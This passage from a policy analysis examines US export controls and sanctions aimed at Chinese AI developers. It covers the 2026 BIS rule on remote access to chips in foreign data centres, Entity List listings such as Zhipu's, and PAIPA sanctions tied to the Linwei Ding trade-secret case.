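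The rule applies whichever foreign country the data centre is in. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as covering data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, but the embargo list applies to the location of the customer's headquarters. A data centre in Norway with a large Chinese tenant is therefore covered, while one in Texas appears not to be, because delivering a chip within the United States is not an export. The 2024 proposal would have applied to the Texas operator, and the Remote Access Security Act could let BIS regulate it.

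As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a chip distributor cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who will rent the chips from its buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to do "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership by people in the restricted places. The control also covers indirect access, so if a Singaporean cloud company rents 2,000 chips and sublets them to a developer in Beijing, the developer is the restricted customer.

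Morrison Foerster describes three further provisions that make the section harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the computing power of facilities that a network joins so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a training cluster between two buildings.
- **Later changes of use.** A new use counts as an in-country transfer, so a data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian banks needs a licence before it turns them over to a large Chinese tenant, even if it was not party to the original export.
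- **No minimum American content.** The usual 25% allowance for American parts in foreign-made systems does not apply. If a $10 million system contained $2 million of covered American chips, the share would be 20%, but a company that knew of the restricted use would still need a licence.

The section does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the ones online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos for each person. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. A Chinese owner of a video app could therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to rank videos. The exception is hard to enforce because the same chips can train a language model. The operator therefore has to know who its customer is and something about what the customer is running.

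BIS will review licence applications case by case. On paper, this is more generous than its policy on shipping the most powerful chips to China, which it generally does not allow. A Chinese developer with little hope of importing a chip could still benefit from a licence that lets a foreign data centre install the chip and rent it out.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power is "significant" when the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips concerned exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

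Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so this is about 95 servers. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second and has a TPP of about 36,000. Around 333 B200s reach the threshold, which is fewer than five 72-chip racks. Some newer Blackwell chips are faster on four-bit numbers, so even fewer of them are needed.

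Companies training the largest models use tens of thousands of chips, far more than 760. 760 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn control on model weights.

Smaller projects fit under the limit. The same chips could train the 100-billion-parameter student from the earlier example, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations, in just under four months. Late-stage distillation can need far less computation. Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or little more than a minute on the same chips. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model must generate many attempts at each problem. But a company that already has a strong base model can teach it a good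 deal from another model's answers without coming near the threshold. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the training of large models than to stopping distillation.

BIS is less clear about whose use counts towards the total. Its explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 400 H100s in the same data centre, neither would reach the threshold alone, but together they would use about 12.7 million TPP. A cautious operator would count their use together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. It also suggests that industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

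A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model across them, because the machines would have to exchange results constantly, which would require linking the sites. It could still run separate experiments at each site or use the chips to answer customers' requests.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's other main requirement is that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

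The country requirement applies even when no Chinese customer is involved. A supplier needs a licence to sell 20 chips to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur for analysing scans, although 20 chips are far below the threshold in section 744.24. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the supplier files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence, but only if it does not intend to serve restricted customers above the threshold. A Japanese cloud company with a data centre there needs a licence whichever customers it intends to serve.

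BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them.

### When the requirements begin

The rule took effect on 19 November, with a 90-day period for data centres that were already serving restricted customers. Some news reports got the timing wrong. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days, ABC News said it had taken effect on 16 November, when BIS released the text, and CyberScoop applied the 90 days to pending chip sales. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, gives the resulting deadlines for shipments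 and existing services.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirements begin for new shipments and changes of use |
| 21 December 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving restricted customers above the threshold must have a licence to continue |

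BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the rule into effect without first asking for comments, but it can still amend the rule in response to comments it receives. The same document narrows the ways foreign chip factories can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, and deletes the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights.

### Why BIS controls the chips and not the rental

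BIS wrote the rule as an end-use control, of the kind that the EAR have long contained for weapons work. Section 744.24 still regulates the movement of a chip, and the rental is the use that makes a licence necessary. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. That would have meant abandoning BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, and might have raised the question of whether access to software or an AI model is an export too. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule significantly narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

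The legal basis looks solid for new shipments. Nvidia's sale of chips to a data centre abroad is plainly an export, or a reexport if the chips leave from another foreign country, and the 2018 act lets BIS control exports because of their end use.

BIS has a weaker case when the data centre already owns the chips, because it has to argue that taking on a Chinese tenant changes their end use and is therefore an in-country transfer. That fits the wording of the EAR, but an operator could reply that it still uses the chips to rent out computing time and that only its customers have changed. The argument is even harder to make for services that began before 19 November, because the operator may not have shipped, transferred or changed anything since the rule took effect. Yet under section 744.24 it must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". This is closer to a threat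 to withhold the next delivery of chips than to a penalty for breaking the rule. It may work anyway, since a data centre company that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers.

An operator would have few ways to contest this in court, because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The operator would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It could argue that Congress would not need the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to add remote access to the law, if BIS already had power over such access. BIS could answer that it has regulated chips, as the existing law allows, and that an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. If the bill became law, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, which would remove most of the doubt about existing services.

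Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls" and writes that sending advanced chips abroad "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries already required a licence. Read broadly, "for" could cover chips that a Malaysian company bought to serve a Chinese tenant. But BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, and operators had good reason to rely on that.

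Whether earlier chip shipments broke the rules matters even to companies that stop serving Chinese customers. If they did, General Prohibition Ten could make it illegal for anyone who knows about the violation to use, service or resell those chips. A bank that took the chips as security for a loan would also face legal risk. If the shipments were lawful, the operator needs to consider only its current conduct.

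### The Treasury's part in the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

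The statement followed a public dispute. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.) On the day BIS released the rule, Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. In response, the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024.

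The fact that other departments wrote the rule probably does not make it invalid, because BIS issued it under its own powers and agencies often take direction from the White House. But it may make the rule harder to apply, because BIS officials have to decide what "linked" and "recommender system" mean in real cases, judge licence applications and investigate violations under a text they did not write. Exporters will watch how readily BIS grants licences.

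### Arguments over the rule

Supporters can point out that a chip does the same work wherever it is. They can argue that if the United States will not let a Chinese developer buy 10,000 of the most advanced chips, it should not let the developer use 10,000 of them in Johor. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use such computing power to train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

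Data centres are also a more practical target than API accounts, since a distiller's account can look like an ordinary programmer's. A customer at the TPP threshold rents 760 H100s, which costs about $13 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A data centre operator can reasonably be expected to know who is paying a bill of that size. Operators also depend on American chips to grow, which gives the US government some leverage over them. A determined buyer can still rent through a shell company, but that company would have to convince the operator that it was a genuine customer.

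Parekh argues that the US government chose most of the old arrangement for good reasons. When Chinese companies rent, the chips stay outside China and American suppliers earn the revenue. Washington can also press the operator to end the service, which it cannot do with a chip in Shanghai. But once a developer in Beijing has downloaded the weights of a model it trained in Malaysia, ending the rental does not take the model away. The case for allowing rentals is therefore stronger when the chips are used only to run existing models than when they are used to train new ones. Section 744.24 does not make this distinction.

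Critics can also say that the rule does not address smuggling. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips. The rule also gives Chinese developers who can no longer rent chips more reason to buy smuggled ones. The five-country licence requirement partly answers this criticism, because it lets BIS examine a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia before the chips leave. It does less to stop a smuggler who moves to a sixth country, at least until the commerce secretary adds that country to the list.

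The country requirement is also hard to reconcile with the administration's complaint in 2025 that the diffusion rule gave dozens of countries "second-tier status". A Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs a licence for chips that an American company next door can import without one. The new list is much shorter, has no national caps and, according to BIS, reflects a specific risk of diversion, but the hospital in Kuala Lumpur still needs a licence. BIS could help by exempting small orders placed by buyers with no Chinese ownership.

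Cloud and server companies bear much of the immediate cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure does not separate lost business from business waiting for a licence, and some of the deals might have failed anyway. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and use overseas chips mainly to run finished models. They would then train on domestic chips or whatever American chips they can import, which is roughly the rule's aim. This would also give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

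## Putting AI developers on the Entity List

The Entity List lets BIS single out one company and require a licence to send it nearly anything American, whereas the remote access rule applies to large customers headquartered in China, whatever they have done. BIS listed the Chinese model developer Zhipu in January 2025. A government committee later approved listing DeepSeek, but the Commerce Department held the listing back. BIS has not publicly based any listing on distillation.

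### How a company gets on the list

The rule that listed Zhipu, published in the Federal Register (2025), sets out the legal standard. The government needs reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. It does not have to show that the company broke an export rule or any other US law.

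The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so any participating department can block it.

A listing takes effect through a rule in the Federal Register, which BIS can publish without prior notice or public comment. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. For Zhipu, the requirement covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Suppliers had until 18 February 2025, about a month, to complete shipments already on their way.

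When BIS adds entities to the list, it publishes their names, aliases and addresses, and a sentence or two of reasons. In Zhipu's case, it did not identify a military project, customer or product. Just Security explains that the evidence behind listings is undisclosed and often includes classified intelligence, so a listing can be legally secure even though outsiders cannot judge whether it was justified.

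A listed company can ask the committee to remove it. BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare, but the company must also persuade every department, which is presumably harder. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) reports that in November 2025 BIS removed an entity listed under China after commitments to improve export compliance. BIS can also remove organisations for diplomatic reasons. The rule that added Zhipu removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organisations to make energy cooperation with India easier.

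### The listings so far

BIS put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List well before the dispute over distillation. In 2019 it added SenseTime, iFlytek and others over surveillance and repression in Xinjiang.

On 16 January 2025, three days after the diffusion rule took effect, BIS added Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, and nine related companies to the Entity List. It said they advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) said they would be the first measure to target Chinese model makers directly, but the Zhipu listing had already done so.

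In March 2025 BIS added six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese cloud computing company, to the Entity List for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. The same round included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. BIS added another 32 entities in September, 23 of them in China. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, says that round focused on companies that help China's military, and counts more than 3,400 entities on the whole list.

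The additions then stopped for months. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found none since October 2025. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listings. Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

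In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not allege any actual diversion. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

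BIS did not mention distillation in its reasons for any of these listings. The reasons for listing DeepSeek might include it, but Commerce had not published that entry when Reuters reported on it. The committee approved the listing before OpenAI and Anthropic gave their detailed accounts in February 2026, although OpenAI had first accused DeepSeek in January 2025. A senior State Department official had raised other concerns with Reuters, saying that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

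BIS could probably list a company for distillation without new legislation, because the existing standard covers any activity contrary to American foreign policy. The House bill on model theft would require the committee to vote on companies that the government identifies as extracting models. BIS may prefer to cite military links or chip smuggling instead, since it has relied on those grounds before and citing them would not reveal how American developers trace false accounts.

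### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

A listing normally covers only the legal entities that BIS names, which is why Zhipu and its related companies have ten entries. If Zhipu opened another subsidiary, a supplier could sell to it without a licence, provided the supplier did not know the goods were going on to a listed company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap on 29 September 2025. Its *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced that the restrictions would apply automatically to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. The rule counts indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If Zhipu owned 30% of a Singaporean start-up and a listed Inspur company owned 20%, the start-up would face the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS treats a significant minority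 holding as a red flag.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, the metals that chip, car and defence companies need.

BIS has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that decision to the latest round of trade talks. Exporters do not have to apply the 50% test for now, but they will have to trace the ownership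 of their foreign customers if the BIS suspension lapses in January.

### What listing Moonshot would change

Suppose the committee voted to list Moonshot, which the White House accuses of distilling Fable, on the same terms as Zhipu.

| Activity | Now | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot buys the most advanced AI chips | Needs a licence, which BIS generally refuses | Little change |
| Moonshot buys moderately powerful chips, such as the H200 | BIS considers licences case by case | Presumption of denial |
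| Moonshot buys ordinary American servers or software | Usually no licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Moonshot rents more than about 760 H100s abroad | Chips for the data centre need a licence | Same requirement, with approval probably less likely |
| Moonshot uses an American model through an API | Usually no licence, though the developer may refuse service | Still no licence for most answers |
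| An American company downloads Kimi K3 | Lawful | Lawful |
| An American company pays to use Moonshot's API | Lawful | Lawful, but sending private code or designs could need a licence |

Listing Moonshot would change the rules most for ordinary products. Its suppliers would have to apply for a licence to sell it an American network switch or a standard business program. How much that hurt Moonshot would depend on whether Chinese suppliers had good substitutes. Moonshot could still buy most foreign-made equipment that contained little American technology. BIS has attached a broader foreign direct product rule to some listings, including Huawei's, but not to Zhipu's.

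Losing the chance to buy H200s could matter more to an AI developer than losing the switches and programs. But existing rules control the computing power that Moonshot seems to need most. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. The remote access rule could cause much of that loss without a listing.

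A listing might make smaller rentals harder to get. Under BIS's old reading, renting a chip to a listed company would still not be an export. But BIS could argue that Moonshot is the end user of chips bought specifically to serve it. An operator that depends on American chips might turn Moonshot away to avoid that risk.

A listing would do less about distillation, because most of a model's answers are not subject to the EAR. Sending Moonshot any answer that did count as unpublished technology would require a licence, even if the answer were EAR99 and most other Chinese customers could receive it without one. That would give an American developer another reason to refuse Moonshot's business, but it would not help the developer recognise Moonshot behind a reseller's account.

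The Entity List restricts what people send to a company but not what they receive from it, so Americans could still download and use Kimi K3. An American engineer who fixed a bug in Moonshot's software and emailed the private code to the company would be exporting to a listed party. Posting the fix publicly would not count as such an export, because published software is exempt.

Americans could also keep paying Moonshot, since a listing does not freeze money or forbid purchases. But a customer of Moonshot's API might need a licence to send prompts containing unpublished source code to Moonshot's servers. The customer could avoid this problem by running K3 on its own machines or through an unrelated American host. Moonshot might therefore lose some API revenue while its model stayed just as popular. Just Security also expects a listing to create screening work for American cloud companies,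 API resellers and model platforms that do business with the listed lab or its affiliates.

### Z.AI since its listing

Zhipu said that being added to the Entity List would not have a big impact on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. The company had an interest in reassuring customers and investors, but its later record is consistent with the claim. It released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, both among the strongest open-weight models at the time, and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

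The joint federal advisory of September 2026 also accuses Z.AI of distillation. If Z.AI did any of this after it was listed in January 2025, the listing did not stop it from using American models.

Z.AI's progress shows that a developer can remain competitive after a listing, though it might have released better models, or released them sooner, if it had been free to buy American products. Z.AI has not obviously fallen behind DeepSeek and Moonshot, which faced the same chip rules but were not on the list. This suggests that the listing added little to the burden of the chip rules. The conclusion is tentative because the comparison covers only three companies, which differ greatly in money and staff.

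### Whether a listing would deter distillation

Just Security favours listing a company first, then imposing financial sanctions if the conduct continues. On this view, the threat of harsher measures matters more than the immediate damage because it gives a Chinese lab a reason to negotiate. A listing can also deter partners who are not legally required to avoid the company. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) expected Zhipu's listing to affect business confidence and the company's work with foreign organisations.

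American suppliers have good reason to take the list seriously. CSIS had counted seven export enforcement actions in 2026 when it wrote, and six came from Entity List violations. Suppliers can also use the list to see which customers to avoid. One of Reuters's sources considered this most valuable for obscure companies, whose real business a supplier may not know. The warning would add little in Moonshot's case, since the White House has already accused the company publicly.

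The threat of listing deters distillation only if labs believe they can avoid being listed by giving it up. BIS has given them little reason to believe this, because its published reasons for listings concern military work, human rights and chips. A lab that stopped distilling could still be listed, and every department on the committee would then have to agree to remove it.

The delay over DeepSeek also weakened the threat. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44–0 vote in April for H.R. 8169, a bill to speed up decisions on the list. But if Reuters's account is right, the committee of departments had already made its decisions and the delay was in publishing them, so a deadline for publication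 would address the problem more directly.

Kessler's caution is easier to defend when the target is a software company like Moonshot. China can answer a listing by restricting rare earth exports, and the United States would be taking that risk to deny Moonshot chips that BIS can already refuse to license and other products that the company may be able to replace. Listing Megaspeed puts much more pressure on the company because its business depends on American chips.

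## Financial sanctions for stolen AI secrets

Placing a company on the Entity List restricts what people can send to it. Blocking sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers, also cover the company's money, contracts and sales. Once the government blocks a company, American banks must freeze any of its property that they hold, and Americans "are generally prohibited from engaging in transactions" with it (OFAC, 2026).

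Most EAR restrictions apply only when someone moves an item subject to the EAR. Blocking sanctions apply to the company itself, whether the deal involves an American chip or a Chinese consultant's time. They also extend automatically to any business in which blocked parties own 50% or more. BIS has suspended its own version of that ownership test, but OFAC's is in force.

The sanctions can reach foreigners too. A Singaporean customer is normally free to pay a blocked Chinese company. But if the customer pays in dollars, the money usually passes through an American bank, which has to freeze it. The customer may then face penalties for causing the bank to handle the payment. OFAC can fine an American company that breaks the rules by mistake, because civil liability does not depend on intent.

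### The emergency powers and the cyber order

Most blocking sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, then issues an executive order listing the kinds of conduct that can lead to sanctions. Treasury names the people and companies it believes meet the criteria. It needs no court approval and gives no warning, since a warning would let the target move its money.

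The order most relevant to AI theft is Executive Order 13694 on malicious cyber activity, which President Obama signed in 2015 and later presidents amended. Among other things, it allows sanctions for gaining or trying to gain unauthorised access to an American's computers from abroad, if this is likely to cause a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Zhou Shuai, a Chinese data broker who had sold documents stolen from an American defence contractor, on that ground. The order also covers companies abroad that knowingly use trade secrets stolen by hacking.

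If hackers stole a developer's weights and a company in Shanghai knowingly ran them, Treasury could block the company even if it had no part in the break-in. It is less clear whether the criteria for sanctions cover distillation. The accused companies allegedly used false identities to get into services that had refused to deal with them, and Treasury could reasonably call that unauthorised access. An accused company would reply that the developer issued the account, took the payment and answered every prompt, so the company only broke a contract. But courts usually defer to the government on who meets the criteria, so this argument might fail.

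### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA, covers trade secret theft, whether or not it involves hacking. It names no country, but Steptoe's *New Sanctions Authority for Theft of US Trade Secrets by Foreign Persons* notes that the act's sponsor, Senator Chris Van Hollen, made clear in a press statement that China was a main target.

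The president must report periodically to Congress on foreigners who qualify for sanctions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023), a person qualifies if they knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, and the theft is likely to cause a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. People who gave significant financial, material or technological support to the theft also qualify, as do companies that the thief or the supporter owns or controls. The theft must have taken place on or after 5 January 2023, when the Act became law.

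The president must impose at least five of about a dozen possible penalties on a company. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the options include blocking, placement on the Entity List, bans on financial transactions and visa restrictions. The president can waive the penalties if that is in the national interest.

Sanctions are compulsory once the president names someone, but the president decides whom to name, and no one was named in the first three years.

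The Act is well suited to stolen weights, because developers keep the weights secret and their value depends on that secrecy. It is a poor fit for distillation because any paying customer can read a model's answers, which makes them hard to call secret, although the hidden reasoning behind them might qualify as secret.

### The first use, in February 2026

The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, in a case unrelated to China or AI. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) names the targets as Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national; his company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero; and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes the business as a network that resold hacking tools stolen from an American company.

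Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk and Matrix under the cyber order on the same day, which is why OFAC's notice, *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), combines several programmes. The cyber order alone would have frozen their property, so the new Act added little in that case except to show that the government was willing to use it.

### The October 2026 sanctions over Google's secrets

The second use concerned AI. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January a federal jury had convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets about the chips and systems that Google uses for AI computing. The jury also convicted Ding of economic espionage, but in August the judge threw those counts out for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions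 on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to 12 months in prison and that the Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts. Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the department's grounds for each name.

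| Entity | What it is | Ground for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | The company Ding founded in 2023 | Knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management (MiraclePlus) | A Beijing venture capital firm that runs a start-up programme | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Phase I and Phase II | Two funds that MiraclePlus manages | Owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |
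| Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan | A company that the Phase I fund owns outright | Owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |

According to the department, Ding cited experience with Google's internal systems when he applied to MiraclePlus, and advertised that Zhisuan could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure for use in China. MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the five penalties the government chose, the fewest the law allows. The first blocked the entities' property and banned all transactions with them except the import of goods. The other four barred American banks from lending any of the entities more than $10 million in a year, prohibited foreign exchange dealings and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and forbade Americans to buy significant amounts of their shares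 or debt. These four add little, since blocking already rules out nearly all such dealings.

A general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use, gives Americans until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that the licence does not cover Zhisuan, and that the department did not find that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

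MiraclePlus denies having invested. *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares the denial with the records. The court file in Ding's case contains an agreement dated 20 November 2023, under which the Phase II fund would pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7% of Zhisuan. But China's company register shows Ding as the only shareholder since the company's founding. One explanation is that both sides signed and the deal then fell through. If so, MiraclePlus gave Ding a place in its programme and a chance to present the company, which is much weaker evidence of "significant" support than an investment would be.

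The commentary also objects that Ding began taking files in May 2022, so money promised in November 2023 could not have helped with the theft. The objection is fair for the word "support", but the Act also covers goods or services provided "to benefit significantly from" a theft. Giving a business a place in a start-up programme could fit that wording if the business depended on the stolen designs.

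More worrying for investors, the Act requires the thief to have acted knowingly, but supporters can be sanctioned even if they didn't know about the theft. MiraclePlus has backed more than 500 young companies on standard terms, and seed investors rarely inspect a founder's code. MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's trial and had no chance to answer the accusation before the sanctions.

The direct financial damage to MiraclePlus is probably small. The government named its yuan funds, whose assets are mostly in China, but not its dollar fund. The start-ups MiraclePlus has backed are not blocked either if it holds less than a tenth of each, as is usual for its programme. But Huxiu expects MiraclePlus's dollar investors, banks and partners to review their ties to it anyway, and an American investor would need a licence to buy a stake in one of the start-ups from a blocked fund.

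That makes backers a possible target in future cases. A venture fund has more reason to fear losing its dollar investors than a thief has to fear an American fine. But the October action does not show that the government can use the Act against distillation. Ding copied confidential documents as an employee, and a jury had already found that they were trade secrets.

### Bessent's threat and what followed

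Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction model developers on 21 July 2026, a few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but would examine prominent Chinese ones for signs of theft. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, as SiliconANGLE reported.

The next day, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and in September three federal agencies accused six Chinese developers. Either accusation could have led to sanctions. But none of the five entities sanctioned in October was among the six, and Treasury does not appear to have blocked any of the six by early December. Treasury's main contribution in November was to the remote access rule, which restricts the chips those developers rent.

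Bessent was probably right that Treasury has the power to impose sanctions. The cyber order gives Treasury a plausible basis for blocking a company that ran thousands of false accounts. H.R. 8283, the House bill on model theft, would provide a clearer basis by explicitly authorising blocking sanctions for extraction.

### What blocking Moonshot would mean for American companies

If Treasury blocked Moonshot under IEEPA, American companies would have to stop using its API, because they could no longer pay Moonshot or receive services from it. A company that still owed Moonshot for last month's use would have to pay the money into a frozen account. Buying access through a reseller in Singapore would also be prohibited, since the rules cover indirect dealings. A general licence like the one for MiraclePlus could give customers about three months to move to another model.

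If sanctions blocked Moonshot, a cloud company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines would have to end any revenue sharing with Moonshot. If it had downloaded the weights under a free licence, it would pay Moonshot nothing and might have no dealings with it at all. A website that lets developers publish their models would be in a harder position, because keeping Moonshot's account open would mean providing a service to a blocked company. The site would probably close the account, even if copies uploaded by other users stayed available.

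A company that has built a product on K3 already has a copy of the model and can keep the product running without contacting Moonshot. But if Moonshot were blocked, the company could not buy technical support or a commercial licence from it, and sending Moonshot an improvement to the software might count as providing a service. The company's bank, investors or a cautious customer might ask it to replace the model even if the law did not require it. According to Just Security, blocking would raise "hard questions" for such companies.

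It is unclear whether Moonshot still has a legal interest in weights it has given away. OFAC defines property very broadly, and Moonshot may claim copyright in the file and attach conditions to its use. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that OFAC could not block certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own, change or withdraw them. Moonshot cannot withdraw copies of K3 from other people's computers either, but a licence gives it a better claim to ownership than anyone had over those programs.

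### Whether published weights are informational materials

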